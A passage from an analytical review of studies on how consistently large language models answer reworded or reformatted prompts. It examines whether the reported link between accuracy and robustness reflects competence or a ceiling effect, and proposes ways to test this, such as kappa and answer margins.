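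### What the correlation leaves open

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare their results with a random baseline, which assumes that a model has the same chance of being right on every item and that its 24 answers are independent. For IMDB, this baseline gives a robustness of 33% to 54%, well below what the models achieved. But beating the baseline shows that errors cluster on particular items, which happens on nearly every test because some items are harder than others. For example, a model that always gets the same 95% of items right and gives the same wrong answer each time to the other 5% is perfectly consistent, while the baseline for its accuracy is about 29%.

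The direction of cause is also unclear, because accuracy and robustness are calculated from the same 24 outputs. For example, a model might answer every question correctly except when tabs replace the spaces in its prompt, as they do in 8 of the 24 configurations. That sensitivity alone would reduce its accuracy to 67% and its robustness to 0%.

The tasks differ in format as well as difficulty. A model that always misses a yes-or-no question gives the same answer every time, while a model that always misses a ten-option question can give nine different answers. The two easiest tasks both had two possible answers, which may account for some of their higher consistency.

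The study also cannot separate the effect of wording from that of sampling, because each configuration ran only once per item, at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.6. Some changes in the output may therefore have come from random draws, as in the two-prompt example at the start of this section. Repeated runs of a single configuration would show how many of the changes did.

Comparing models with equal or nearly equal accuracy on the same task gives better evidence, because it rules out both the floor and differences in format as explanations. Some of these comparisons fit the paper's claim. On FinQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash both had 43% accuracy and almost the same robustness (0.56 and 0.57). But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's two open models differed in accuracy by only one point, while the larger one was robust on 78% of questions and the smaller one on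 56%. With 100 questions, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 points. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that models can differ in this way, but consider the effect modest compared with the overall trend.

Romanou and colleagues found an even sharper contrast and argue that one cannot infer robustness from average performance. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B had almost the same accuracy on unaltered questions (78.6% and 78.5%). Adding five quotation marks at each end of the prompt lowered Claude's accuracy by 1.9 points and Qwen's by 16.5. If accuracy on these benchmarks measures skill, a difference in skill cannot easily explain the difference between these drops.

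The two results are more compatible than they look. The 92.4% comes mostly from comparing easy tasks with hard ones, and a model may well be more consistent on film reviews than on graduate-level physics. But a company choosing a model for one task is comparing models of similar accuracy, and the trend is little help in choosing between them.

### Separating competence from a ceiling

For two-version tests, κ, which corrects agreement for chance, can show whether agreement is more than a by-product of high accuracy. Suppose two versions agree on correctness for 91% of items. If the model is 60% accurate on both, unrelated errors would give 52% agreement, so κ is 0.81. If it is 95% accurate on both, unrelated errors would give 90.5% agreement, so κ is only 0.05, and errors on one version barely predict errors on the other. κ should rise with accuracy if competence makes a model's behaviour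 more systematic, but not if raw agreement rises only because high accuracy leaves less room for disagreement.

An experimenter could also measure skill and consistency on separate data, for example by measuring accuracy on one plain wording and consistency on the others. Sensitivity to tabs would then not lower the estimate of skill. To test whether skill causes consistency, the experimenter could train a model further on the task using only the plain wording, then check whether its answers to unfamiliar wordings become more consistent than the gain in accuracy would produce by itself.

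Margins would provide the most detailed evidence because, unlike accuracy, they have no ceiling at 100%. On a multiple-choice question, the margin is the right option's score minus the highest score among the wrong options, and the experimenter can record how much each rewording changes it. Training might widen the margin while rewordings shift it as much as before, in which case a stronger disturbance could still change the answer. Or training might make the model less sensitive to wording, so that rewordings shift the margin less. Either change would raise both accuracy and consistency, so a plot of one against the other could not show which had happened.
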